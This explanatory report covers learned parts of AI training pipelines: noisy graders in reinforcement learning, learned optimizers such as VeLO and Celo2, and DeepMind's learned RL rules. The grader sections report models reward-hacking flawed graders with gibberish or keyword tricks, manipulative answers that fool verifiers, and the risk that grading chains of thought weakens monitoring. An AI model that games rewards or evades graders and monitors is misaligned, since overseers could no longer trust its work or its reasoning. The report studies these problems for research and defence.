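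A grader can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). For example, a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a 5% rate of each error.

Suppose the target model writes 1,000 answers and gets 20% right. The grader accepts 190 of the 200 right answers and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 40 of 230 rewards, or 17%, go to wrong answers. Now give the model harder questions, on which it succeeds 2% of the time. The grader accepts 19 of 20 right answers and 49 of 980 wrong ones. Wrong answers now collect 49 of 68 rewards, or 72%, although the grader has not changed. In general, if the model succeeds with probability $p$, and the grader has a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the wrong share is

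$$\frac{\rho^+(1-p)}{\rho^+(1-p) + (1-\rho^-)\,p}$$

Comparing answers within a group can make this worse. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of them is about a third. When it accepts exactly one, that answer gets the advantage of 2.65 from the earlier example, the largest possible in a group of eight.

The table applies the formula to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected. The last column assumes that 20% of the answers, or 20% of the criteria for rubrics, deserve credit.

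| Grader and material | False positives | False negatives | Undeserved share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written check, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 62% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), partly synthetic set | 2.0% | 39.2% | 12% |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 45% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The rows come from studies that determined correctness in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. Language models often lean towards accepting answers, but the AceMath reward model leans strongly towards rejecting them.

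Training can still work when a high share of rewards is undeserved. In the 2% example, a right answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so the gap is $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- = 0.90$, the same as on easy questions. If the errors are random, the wrong answers that get rewarded have little in common, and their effects on the model tend to cancel out over many questions. A theoretical analysis in the survey predicts that learning speed is proportional to the gap, so learning stops when the gap reaches zero and reverses when it is negative.

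Experiments mostly support this. One team inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, collapsed when the team inverted only 30%. In a coding experiment that kept the gap fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

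There is reason to distrust the more favorable of these numbers. Another team gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the model above, random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

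### Written and model-based checks in training

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each answer right or wrong. Its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

Three popular hand-written checkers had a precision above 99% on answers from a strong reasoning model, so nearly every answer they accepted was right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged 86% and was 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science, it was below 60%. Recall was also lower for stronger models, apparently because those models solve the complicated problems whose answers can take many forms.

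The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different graders and averaged its best scores on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 41.0. Training with written rules alone raised this to 55.0. Having a language model with 1.5 billion weights recheck the answers the rules rejected raised it to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer. A separate study in Gupta and Joshi's survey used the same arrangement and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each step taking 6% longer. The agreement between the studies makes the gain fairly believable, though it is small compared with the 14 points from training with the rules alone.

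*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the appeals to estimate how often the written check rejects right answers, then adjusts the training update to compensate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a correction of this kind added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers but failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that resembled the model's own mistakes.

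Replacing the written check altogether is riskier. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on small Python tasks with rewards from a language model, then measured the results with real unit tests. The share of tasks passed peaked at 0.704 with one grader and 0.871 with another; Gupta and Joshi give the graders' sizes as 4 billion and 30 billion weights, respectively. High recall was not enough to make the rewards useful, but the experiment could not separate the harm done by false positives from that done by false negatives. The title refers to a different part of the work, in which randomly inverting up to 15% of the rewards, a whole group at a time, reduced performance by less than 2 points.

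### What grader benchmarks predict

Benchmarks for graders usually present a fixed set of answers and count how many the grader judges correctly. Huang and colleagues ran such a test on answers that the written check had not accepted. They also attacked each grader with many kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers and measured how often these fooled it. The last column gives the highest success rate among six representative kinds of attack.

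| Grader | Precision | Recall | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no extra training | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.5% |
| The same model fine-tuned as a grader | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 61.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

Someone choosing by precision and recall alone would pick general-verifier, which is far easier to fool than xVerify-3B. This may be because general-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while xVerify outputs its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues suspect that a manipulative answer can steer the written reasoning. Larger models are harder to fool on average, but there are exceptions. Attacks on the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math succeeded 12.0% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the general Qwen2.5 of the same size.

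A grader's benchmark accuracy partly predicts how well it trains a model. In one surveyed study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the target model worse than it was before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. Among decent graders, the connection is loose. A member of the xVerify family was far more accurate than a popular written checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through checklists scored below specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but trained better models.

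One cause is that the answers on a benchmark stay the same while the target model keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also made more errors on hard problems, rejecting 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the target model's own answers at the start and end of training.

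### When the target model finds a weakness

Random grading errors mostly slow training down, but errors that follow a pattern can ruin it, even if they are rare at first. If a grader tends to accept any answer with some irrelevant feature, the target model will sooner or later produce such an answer by chance and earn an undeserved reward. Training then makes the feature slightly more common, so the next batch earns more undeserved rewards. Researchers call the result reward hacking. The update rule alone is enough to cause it, without any planning by the model.

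Huang and colleagues observed this with the fine-tuned grader in the second row of the table, which had scored higher on benchmarks than the model it was fine-tuned from. For about 450 rounds of training, its rewards tracked GPT-4o's independent assessment. Then its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment eventually fell steeply, because the target model had begun to submit near-empty answers and gibberish. The best score before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from written rules. When they used xVerify-3B instead, the grader's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

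Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in an otherwise reliable checker so that it accepted any answer containing a certain word. The share of problems the model actually solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A flaw is also harmless if the target model never finds it, which may be why the grader in the table's first row caused no problems in training. A stronger target model might have found that grader's weakness.

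A model-based grader can be repaired, but rarely completely. One team trained a grader on the tricks that had fooled it, which cut false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse in their tests. A fresh search then found new tricks that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### The limits of written checks

Written checks also make many mistakes, even if they look better by comparison. In one audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, 38.5% were correct. In another, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

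Unit tests more often fail by passing an incorrect program than by rejecting a correct one. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Even a formal proof checker certifies only the statement it receives, which may not be the problem someone meant to pose.

A target model can exploit a written check too. On a set of logic puzzles, a checker looked only at the predicted labels, and one trained model learned to list labels instead of working out the rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Written checks have the advantage that a reader can find and correct their mistakes. One audited checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A programmer can delete that exception and know exactly what will change. An automated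 process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable by program whenever possible. A program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the developer reason about what the training rewards. The guide says this mostly won't work for open-ended helpfulness. Nobody has a written test for whether an explanation is clear or a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers usually have to choose between kinds of trained grader, or between a trained grader and slow, expensive human marking.

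### What the grader is allowed to read

A developer has to choose a grader and decide what to show it. Reasoning models write out their step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the grader also reads it and its scores feed into the reward, training may favour reasoning that raises the score, which would make the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

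OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for its reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include hiding the model's chain of thought from automated graders and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes these graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward, which makes them a documented case of learned components in a leading developer's pipeline. OpenAI found no clear loss in how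 well the chains of thought could be monitored, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the chain of thought would make it less useful for monitoring, and says it is improving its internal processes to prevent further accidents.

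## How does a learned optimizer work, and is one used in large training runs?

Filters and graders affect what a model learns from, while the optimizer sets the change to every weight at every step. A learned optimizer replaces the fixed rule of stochastic gradient descent, $U(g) = \alpha g$, with a small network, $U(g, \ldots; \theta)$, where the dots stand for any inputs besides the gradient $g$.

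Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent, so a learned optimizer has to beat more advanced hand-designed rules. Momentum adds up past gradients, $h \leftarrow \beta h + g$, and changes the weight in proportion to $h$. With $\beta = 0.9$, three gradients of 1 in a row build $h$ up to 2.71, but gradients of 1, −1 and 1 leave it at 0.91. The weight moves faster when successive batches give gradients of the same sign. Adam, long the standard choice, also keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides the step by its square root, so a weight with tiny gradients still moves. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. All these rules have settings that someone must choose for each new model, often after many trial runs, and VeLO's developers hoped to remove that work.

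### A network that writes smaller networks

A model's weights are grouped into tensors, such as the grid of numbers in one layer. For each tensor, VeLO runs a copy of a 512-unit LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM receives the mean and variance of the tensor's weights, running averages of the gradient and squared gradient like those in Adam, the current loss, and the fraction of the run that has passed. It outputs the weights for a much smaller network, which has two hidden layers of four units each. This small network runs once for every weight in the tensor, using information about that weight and its gradients, and outputs the change to make.

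Metz and colleagues split the work this way to save computing power. If a model has 100 million weights in 200 tensors, each extra calculation in the small network happens 100 million times per step, and each one in the LSTM only 200 times.

The split also makes VeLO harder to review than its size suggests. The file contains only $\theta$, not the small networks that change the weights. The LSTM generates those networks during the run, separately for each tensor, from inputs that depend on the model and its data.

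### Meta-training with 4,000 TPU-months

To find good values for $\theta$, Metz and colleagues used a method called evolution strategies. It nudges $\theta$ at random in two opposite directions, trains a model with each version, and compares the results. In its basic form, the estimated slope is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i) - L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

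where $L$ is the loss at the end of training, $\epsilon_i$ a random nudge, $\sigma$ its typical size and $P$ the number of nudges.

Suppose $\theta$ were a single number, 0.5, and the only nudge were 0.1, with $\sigma = 0.1$. If the trained model ends with a loss of 2.9 when $\theta$ is 0.6 and 3.1 when it is 0.4, the formula gives −1. The loss falls as $\theta$ rises, so the method raises $\theta$ a little and repeats. Researchers can also compute exact gradients, but the final loss is so sensitive to $\theta$ that meta-training with them often becomes unstable. Averaging over random nudges smooths out this sensitivity.

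The method takes a lot of compute because every value of $L$ requires training a model from start to finish. A program generated the practice tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets and sizes, and it picked quick tasks more often than slow ones. Even so, meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips. This used about 4,000 TPU-months in total, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put at roughly ten times the compute used for GPT-3. Nearly all the practice models were small, and only a few had as many as 25 million weights.

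### Why the loss can stall halfway through

Most earlier learned optimizers were trained for a low average loss over the whole run. Metz and colleagues trained theirs for a low loss at the end, which is usually what users want, and the resulting models ended up with lower losses. But this objective doesn't penalize a high loss midway, and they report that the loss may stop falling for a while or, in extreme cases, rise over part of the run.

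A stall in the loss can be useful if only the final loss counts. Large steps cover distance quickly but keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, which keeps the loss high, while small steps let the weights settle. It may therefore help to take large steps for most of the run and small ones at the end. VeLO's inputs include the fraction of the run completed, so meta-training can produce such a schedule without anyone writing one. When VeLO was used to train the same models for anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end at every length. The step sizes showed signs of a warm-up and a later decay, and they differed by up to a factor of a million between tensors.

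This makes a run harder to monitor. Engineers watch the loss during an expensive run to decide whether to continue, stop, or go back to an earlier saved copy. With VeLO, a flat or rising loss could mean trouble or be a normal part of the schedule, and engineers can't tell which by reading the program. Comparing two runs at the halfway point is also less useful, because the one with the higher loss may finish lower. Written schedules cause a milder form of the same problem, since the loss often falls faster once the learning rate drops, but an engineer can read the schedule to know when to expect the fall.

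Extending a run is also awkward. Metz and colleagues tried several ways on 620 tasks. Continuing past the planned end was the worst option in 52% of the experiments, and restarting the optimizer from scratch often made the loss jump. Keeping VeLO's memory and raising the planned number of steps usually worked best, but it still lost slightly more often than it won against training for the full length from the beginning.

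### Claims and an independent test

The main evidence for VeLO came from 83 small tasks that one chip could each finish in under an hour. Metz and colleagues recorded VeLO's loss after 10,000 steps and worked out how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, needed to match it. VeLO was faster on every task, more than 4 times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single untuned run of VeLO also outperformed NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW was given 1,000 trials per task to find its best settings.

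That is a strong result, but the tasks were similar to those used in meta-training. The paper also reports worse results on less similar tasks. VeLO did worse than written optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs approaching or exceeding 200,000 steps. An 8-billion-weight language model trained unstably with VeLO, and its loss after the same number of steps was worse than with an untuned written optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

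Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry group: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying images and predicting molecular properties. They compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers at default settings. For each task, they set a target based on the best optimizer's typical result after 75% of the budget, then measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. An optimizer that was fastest on all four tasks would score 1, and one that reached no targets would score 0. Validation targets use data held out from training.

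| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, set to finish in 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Within the time limit, Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO reached one. This seriously weakens the claim of faster training, especially as nobody had tuned Adam for these tasks. The scores are coarse, though, because each task contributes at most 0.25. VeLO's loss falls mostly at the end of a run, which could put it at a disadvantage in this benchmark, so Rezk and colleagues also set it to finish early, as in the last row. Its training scores barely changed.

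VeLO reached three validation targets within the time limit, while Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that some of these models were overfitting, meaning that lowering the training loss further made them worse on new data. VeLO takes longer per step, so it completes fewer steps in the same time and may have benefited from stopping early. If so, a user could get much of the same benefit by stopping Adam sooner.

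The test also undermines the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to enter the planned number of steps. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertisements. With 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

### Celo2 learns one step and leaves the rest written

In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues published a learned optimizer that took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. The practice tasks used four sets of pictures (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects) shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Practice runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps. The program adjusted $\theta$ every 50 steps, without waiting for each run to finish, to minimise the average loss rather than the final loss.

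Celo2 manages with so little meta-training partly because most of it is ordinary written code. Much of that code comes from Muon, a written optimizer released in 2024. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) sets out how Muon calculates an update in four lines:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + G$$
$$B = G + \mu m$$
$$O = \text{NS}_5(B)$$
$$U = 0.2\sqrt{\max(r,c)}\;O$$

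$G$ is the gradient for a grid of weights with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, $m$ is the momentum, and $\mu$ is a setting like $\beta$ above. $\text{NS}_5$ stands for five rounds of the Newton-Schulz step, a series of matrix multiplications with tuned constants. The proposed change $B$ may be ten times as strong in one direction as in another. $\text{NS}_5$ makes the strengths roughly equal, so that rarer directions also affect the weights.

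Celo2 keeps this design but replaces $B$ with the output of a small network.

| Step in Celo2 | Learned or written |
|---|---|
| Update running averages of the gradient and its square | Written |
| Scale the inputs to a standard size | Written |
| Combine them into a proposed change for each weight | Learned (two hidden layers of eight units) |
| Apply the Newton-Schulz step | Written |
| Normalize the change, dividing it by its root mean square | Written |
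| Multiply by the step size, on a schedule the user chooses | Written |
| Apply weight decay | Written |
| Update embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) in language models | Written (Adam) |

The hand-written code that runs after the network limits what the network can do, and a reviewer can work out this limit without understanding the network's weights. Normalization gives the change to each tensor a typical size of 1, and the next line multiplies it by the step size. In the largest test, the peak step size was 0.00002, so the typical change to a weight of the model being trained at that point was 0.00002 plus a small amount of decay, whatever the network's output. The network affects the direction of the change and how it is spread over the weights, but not its overall size.

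Moudgil and colleagues kept the step size out of the network because of trouble with *Celo* (2025), an earlier optimizer from largely the same team. *Celo* learned a schedule for the step size as well as an update rule. It needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training but did not work well on large tasks, which the team blames on the learned schedule. They left learning a schedule that works everywhere to future research.

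### How far the tests of Celo2 go

Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. It stayed stable at all three sizes and did better than both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. They also trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any practice run, and Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps.

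The comparison with Muon is more informative about the learned part. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in using the network's output in place of momentum. On a model with 124 million weights, it finished with a loss of 3.35588, while Muon finished with 3.35636. That difference of about 0.0005 is too small to matter when choosing an optimizer. In a separate experiment with 30 million weights, adding the hand-written normalization step lowered the loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Most of Celo2's advantage over earlier learned optimizers may therefore come from its hand-written code.

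The tests were also much smaller than a large training run. The team trained the 1.3-billion-weight model on 10 tokens per weight, half the usual recommendation, because they lacked the computing power for more. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 25 times as many weights, and its training mix has more than 400 times as many tokens. Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon only at 124 million weights. They ran the language experiments in 32-bit arithmetic and left a proper study of lower precision, which saves memory, for later.

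Celo2 needs more memory than Adam. It stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Adam stores three. For a model with 32 billion weights at four bytes per number, the difference is about 256 gigabytes. The Newton-Schulz step also increased running time by a factor of about 1.3, though Muon has a similar slowdown.

### Longer practice runs and restricted outputs

Two papers from later in 2026 describe attempts to fix different weaknesses. The first weakness is that practice runs are too short. Meta-training normally starts each practice run from a fresh model, so the optimizer gets plenty of practice at the beginning of a run and little at the later stages, where earlier errors have built up. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) developed ELO, which saves the model at the point of lowest loss and starts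 80% of later practice runs from a saved point.

This alone made meta-training unstable, so they added a written optimizer as a teacher. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights for the practice model, and the program mixes them:

$$\phi_{n+1} = (1-a)\,\phi_{n+1}^{\text{written}} + a\,\phi_{n+1}^{\text{learned}}$$

As $a$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the objective shifts from imitating the teacher's updates to lowering the practice model's loss. Muon was the best teacher for Celo2.

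After less than 7 GPU-hours of meta-training, the ELO version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. The largest test, which was the closest to a real training run, used a model with 1.3 billion weights and about 10 billion tokens. There, Muon had the lowest loss, though the ELO version still beat the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and they hope larger-scale meta-training will help.

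In October, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restricted what the network can output. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, short ones for recent steps and longer ones for older steps. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with 37,389 weights of its own chooses a coefficient for each period. The change to the group is

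$$\Delta\phi = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

where $S_h$ is the average gradient for period $h$ and $\alpha_h$ its coefficient. An engineer could log the coefficients and see whether an update relied on recent or older gradients. The reason for a particular coefficient would still be buried in the network's weights, but this is easier to inspect than VeLO.

Meta-training the learned optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours. It reached final losses of 3.463 and 4.250 on two tiny language models, compared with 3.810 and 4.268 for Adam. Adam ran at its default settings, so tuning it might close the second gap and perhaps much of the first. On the second model, each training step took 2.3 times as long with the learned optimizer as with Adam, and its stored data took up 466 megabytes, compared with Adam's 55. The results are weak evidence about large runs because the models were so small.

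### What researchers found inside learned optimizers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) analyzed how four early learned optimizers work. They had meta-trained each one on a different small problem, the largest being a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each optimizer received only the gradient as input, and each beat well-tuned hand-written rules on the problem it was trained for.

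The researchers froze an optimizer's memory at a chosen moment, fed in gradients of different sizes, and plotted the resulting change to a weight. For stochastic gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. In the learned optimizers, the line flattened out for very large gradients, which limited how far one unusual batch could move the weights. Programmers often add this safeguard by hand, as gradient clipping. At other moments the line moved up or down, which is the effect of momentum. In some optimizers, the strength of the momentum exactly matched the best hand-tuned setting, and these performed no better than hand-written momentum.

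The researchers also found learning-rate schedules in two of the four optimizers. Even with no gradient, the optimizer's memory drifted along a fixed path, and the slope of the line changed along the way. All four optimizers reduced their step size after large gradients, much as some hand-written rules do, but through a mechanism the researchers had not seen before.

Meta-training had mostly rediscovered methods that people already used, which fits the near-tie between Celo2 and Muon. Learned optimizers are less mysterious as a result, but people still can't review them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that they still lacked a complete picture of how the mechanisms fit together, and suggested that someone might distil them into a simpler formula. Their optimizers were also far simpler than VeLO. Finding momentum in a network shows how the network behaves on the gradients tested, but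 it may behave differently on gradients that only arise in a much larger model.

### The optimizers in current use

Published work on large models relies on written optimizers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes experiments with two of these, Muon and SOAP, on subsets of 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The largest model has 72 billion weights, about 8 billion of which are active for any one token. No learned optimizer described above has succeeded at close to that scale.

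Training runs that use Muon usually also use AdamW for some of the weights. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, for example, Muon updates most of the weights of a 1.2-billion-weight model with a peak learning rate of 0.002, momentum of 0.98 and weight decay of 0.1, and AdamW updates the rest. Anyone with these settings, the formulas and the gradients could recalculate any update. Written rules can also come from an automated search over programs rather than from a person, as with Lion, another short optimizer.

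No known published account describes a frontier training run that used a learned optimizer. People who develop learned optimizers would have good reason to mention one, but Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hand-designed optimizers "remain the dominant choice in practice". Moudgil and colleagues described practical adoption as limited and hoped that their work would eventually be good enough to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Leading developers disclose too little about their pipelines to rule out undisclosed use. But the published results give them little reason to use one, since VeLO was unstable at 8 billion weights and Muon beat the best version of Celo2 at 1.3 billion.

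## Can the reinforcement-learning rule itself be a neural network?

A learned optimizer takes in the gradient of a loss that someone has written. This loss is harder to write in reinforcement learning, because the learner has no correct answers to copy, only rewards to show which of its actions were good. A group at Google DeepMind replaced much of the loss with a neural network, which matched or beat the best hand-written rules in the group's own tests on games.

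Researchers call the learner an agent. Its policy assigns a probability to each action it could take in its environment, such as the moves in a video game. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the game.

### A rule on paper

Many written rules have the agent output a value estimate alongside its policy, which is a forecast of the return. For a single step, the two main terms of the loss in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* are

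$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi(a)\,(G - V), \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(G - V)^2$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability the policy gave to the chosen action, $G$ the return that followed and $V$ the value estimate. The difference $G - V$ is the advantage.

Suppose an agent moves right, an action it had given a probability of 0.4. It forecast a return of 3 and got 5, so the advantage is 2. The policy loss is $-\log 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.83$, and training lowers it by making the move more likely. The value loss is 2, and lowering it raises the forecast towards 5. With a return of 1, the advantage would have been −2 and training would have made the move less likely. The full loss has a third term that encourages the policy to keep trying different actions.

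The main reinforcement-learning rules for language models, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization), also use advantages. Unlike GRPO, PPO estimates them with a separate trained network, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains. People still decided what that network should predict and how its prediction enters the loss.

### Targets from a meta-network

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) set out to learn an entire update rule from data, including what the agent should predict. They called the rule the learned policy gradient, meta-trained it on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and then used it to train agents on Atari games.

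DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, extends the idea to much harder environments. The agent outputs a policy and two lists of 600 numbers, $y$ and $z$, which have no assigned meaning. The list $y$ depends on what the agent observes, and $z$ also depends on the action.

A second network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any game endings. It returns a target for the policy and for each list. In simplified form, the agent's loss is

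$$L = D(\hat{\pi}, \pi) + D(\hat{y}, y) + D(\hat{z}, z) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

The hats mark the targets, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the policy gives 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right, and the meta-network returns targets of 0.3 and 0.7, the first term is about 0.18. Training then makes left less likely and right more likely. An engineer using the written rule could trace such a shift to an advantage of 2, but here can trace it only to the meta-network's calculation.

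The meta-network processes each stretch of play backwards, so a target can depend on what happened later, just as a return does. It also has a slower memory that lasts for the agent's whole training run and adjusts the calculation, so the same stretch of play can produce different targets early and late in training.

Much of the system is still hand-written. People designed the agent's structure, chose the divergence, and kept a conventional value estimate, which $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains using hand-written formulas. The meta-network's inputs also include advantages. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam still updates the agent's weights, so DiscoRL and a learned optimizer replace different parts of the program.

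### Meta-training step by step

Meta-training starts with random weights in the meta-network, which make it a useless rule. Improving it takes a loop of four steps:

1. A population of agents plays, each in its own environment. There were 128 agents for the first rule and 206 for the second.
2. Every agent updates its policy and predictions with the same shared meta-network.
3. The program measures how well the updated agents perform and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected this.
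4. It changes the meta-network in the direction that improves performance, and the agents continue with the new version.

The calculation in the third step produces the meta-gradient. With $\eta$ for the meta-network's weights, $\theta$ for an agent's weights and $J$ for the agent's expected return, it is approximately

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

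Suppose each network had a single weight. If raising $\eta$ by 0.01 makes $\theta$ 0.002 higher after the agent's updates, the first factor is 0.2. If raising $\theta$ by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the return, the second factor is 5. Their product, 1, is positive, so the program raises $\eta$.

DiscoRL calculates its meta-gradient by working back through a limited window of agent updates, whereas VeLO's developers used random nudges. This takes a lot of memory and computing, even with the methods Oh and colleagues used to reduce the burden. Because the window is limited, an update's effects after it closes count only indirectly, if at all.

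From time to time, the program replaces an agent with a fresh one. An agent's lifetime in DiscoRL is 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, according to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026). Without replacements, all the agents would eventually be far into their training, and the meta-network would no longer be trained on how to update new ones.

### Results on games

Oh and colleagues meta-trained their first rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, then froze it and trained new agents with it. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, these agents reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the usual Atari scale, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few very high scores can't inflate it.

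Disco57 scored higher than earlier hand-designed rules and needed less running time than MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. But Disco57 was trained on the same 57 Atari games used for the comparison. This advantage is smaller than it appears because people have also spent years refining hand-designed rules on Atari, though success on other games is better evidence.

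Disco57 transferred to games outside Atari. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a very long dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition, without the extra rewards or hand-made subtasks that people often add. That is impressive for a rule developed on Atari, although the competition was four years old by then.

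For the second rule, Disco103, the team added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to the meta-training environments. Disco103 scored about the same as Disco57 on Atari and higher on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, although neither rule's meta-training included those two benchmarks.

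Oh and colleagues credit the improvement to a larger and more varied set of environments and to more experience. Comparing the two rules doesn't separate these causes, because Disco103's meta-training also used nearly twice as many core-hours. It ran on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, while Disco57's ran on 1,024 for 64 hours.

### What the predictions track

People who write a learning rule by hand choose what the agent's predictions mean, but with Disco57 the researchers had to work out the meaning afterwards. They found that the unlabelled predictions often spiked before important events, such as large rewards. The predictions also carried information about the policy's future entropy, which is how evenly it would spread its probabilities over the actions. They depended on different parts of the screen from those that mattered most to the policy and the value estimate.

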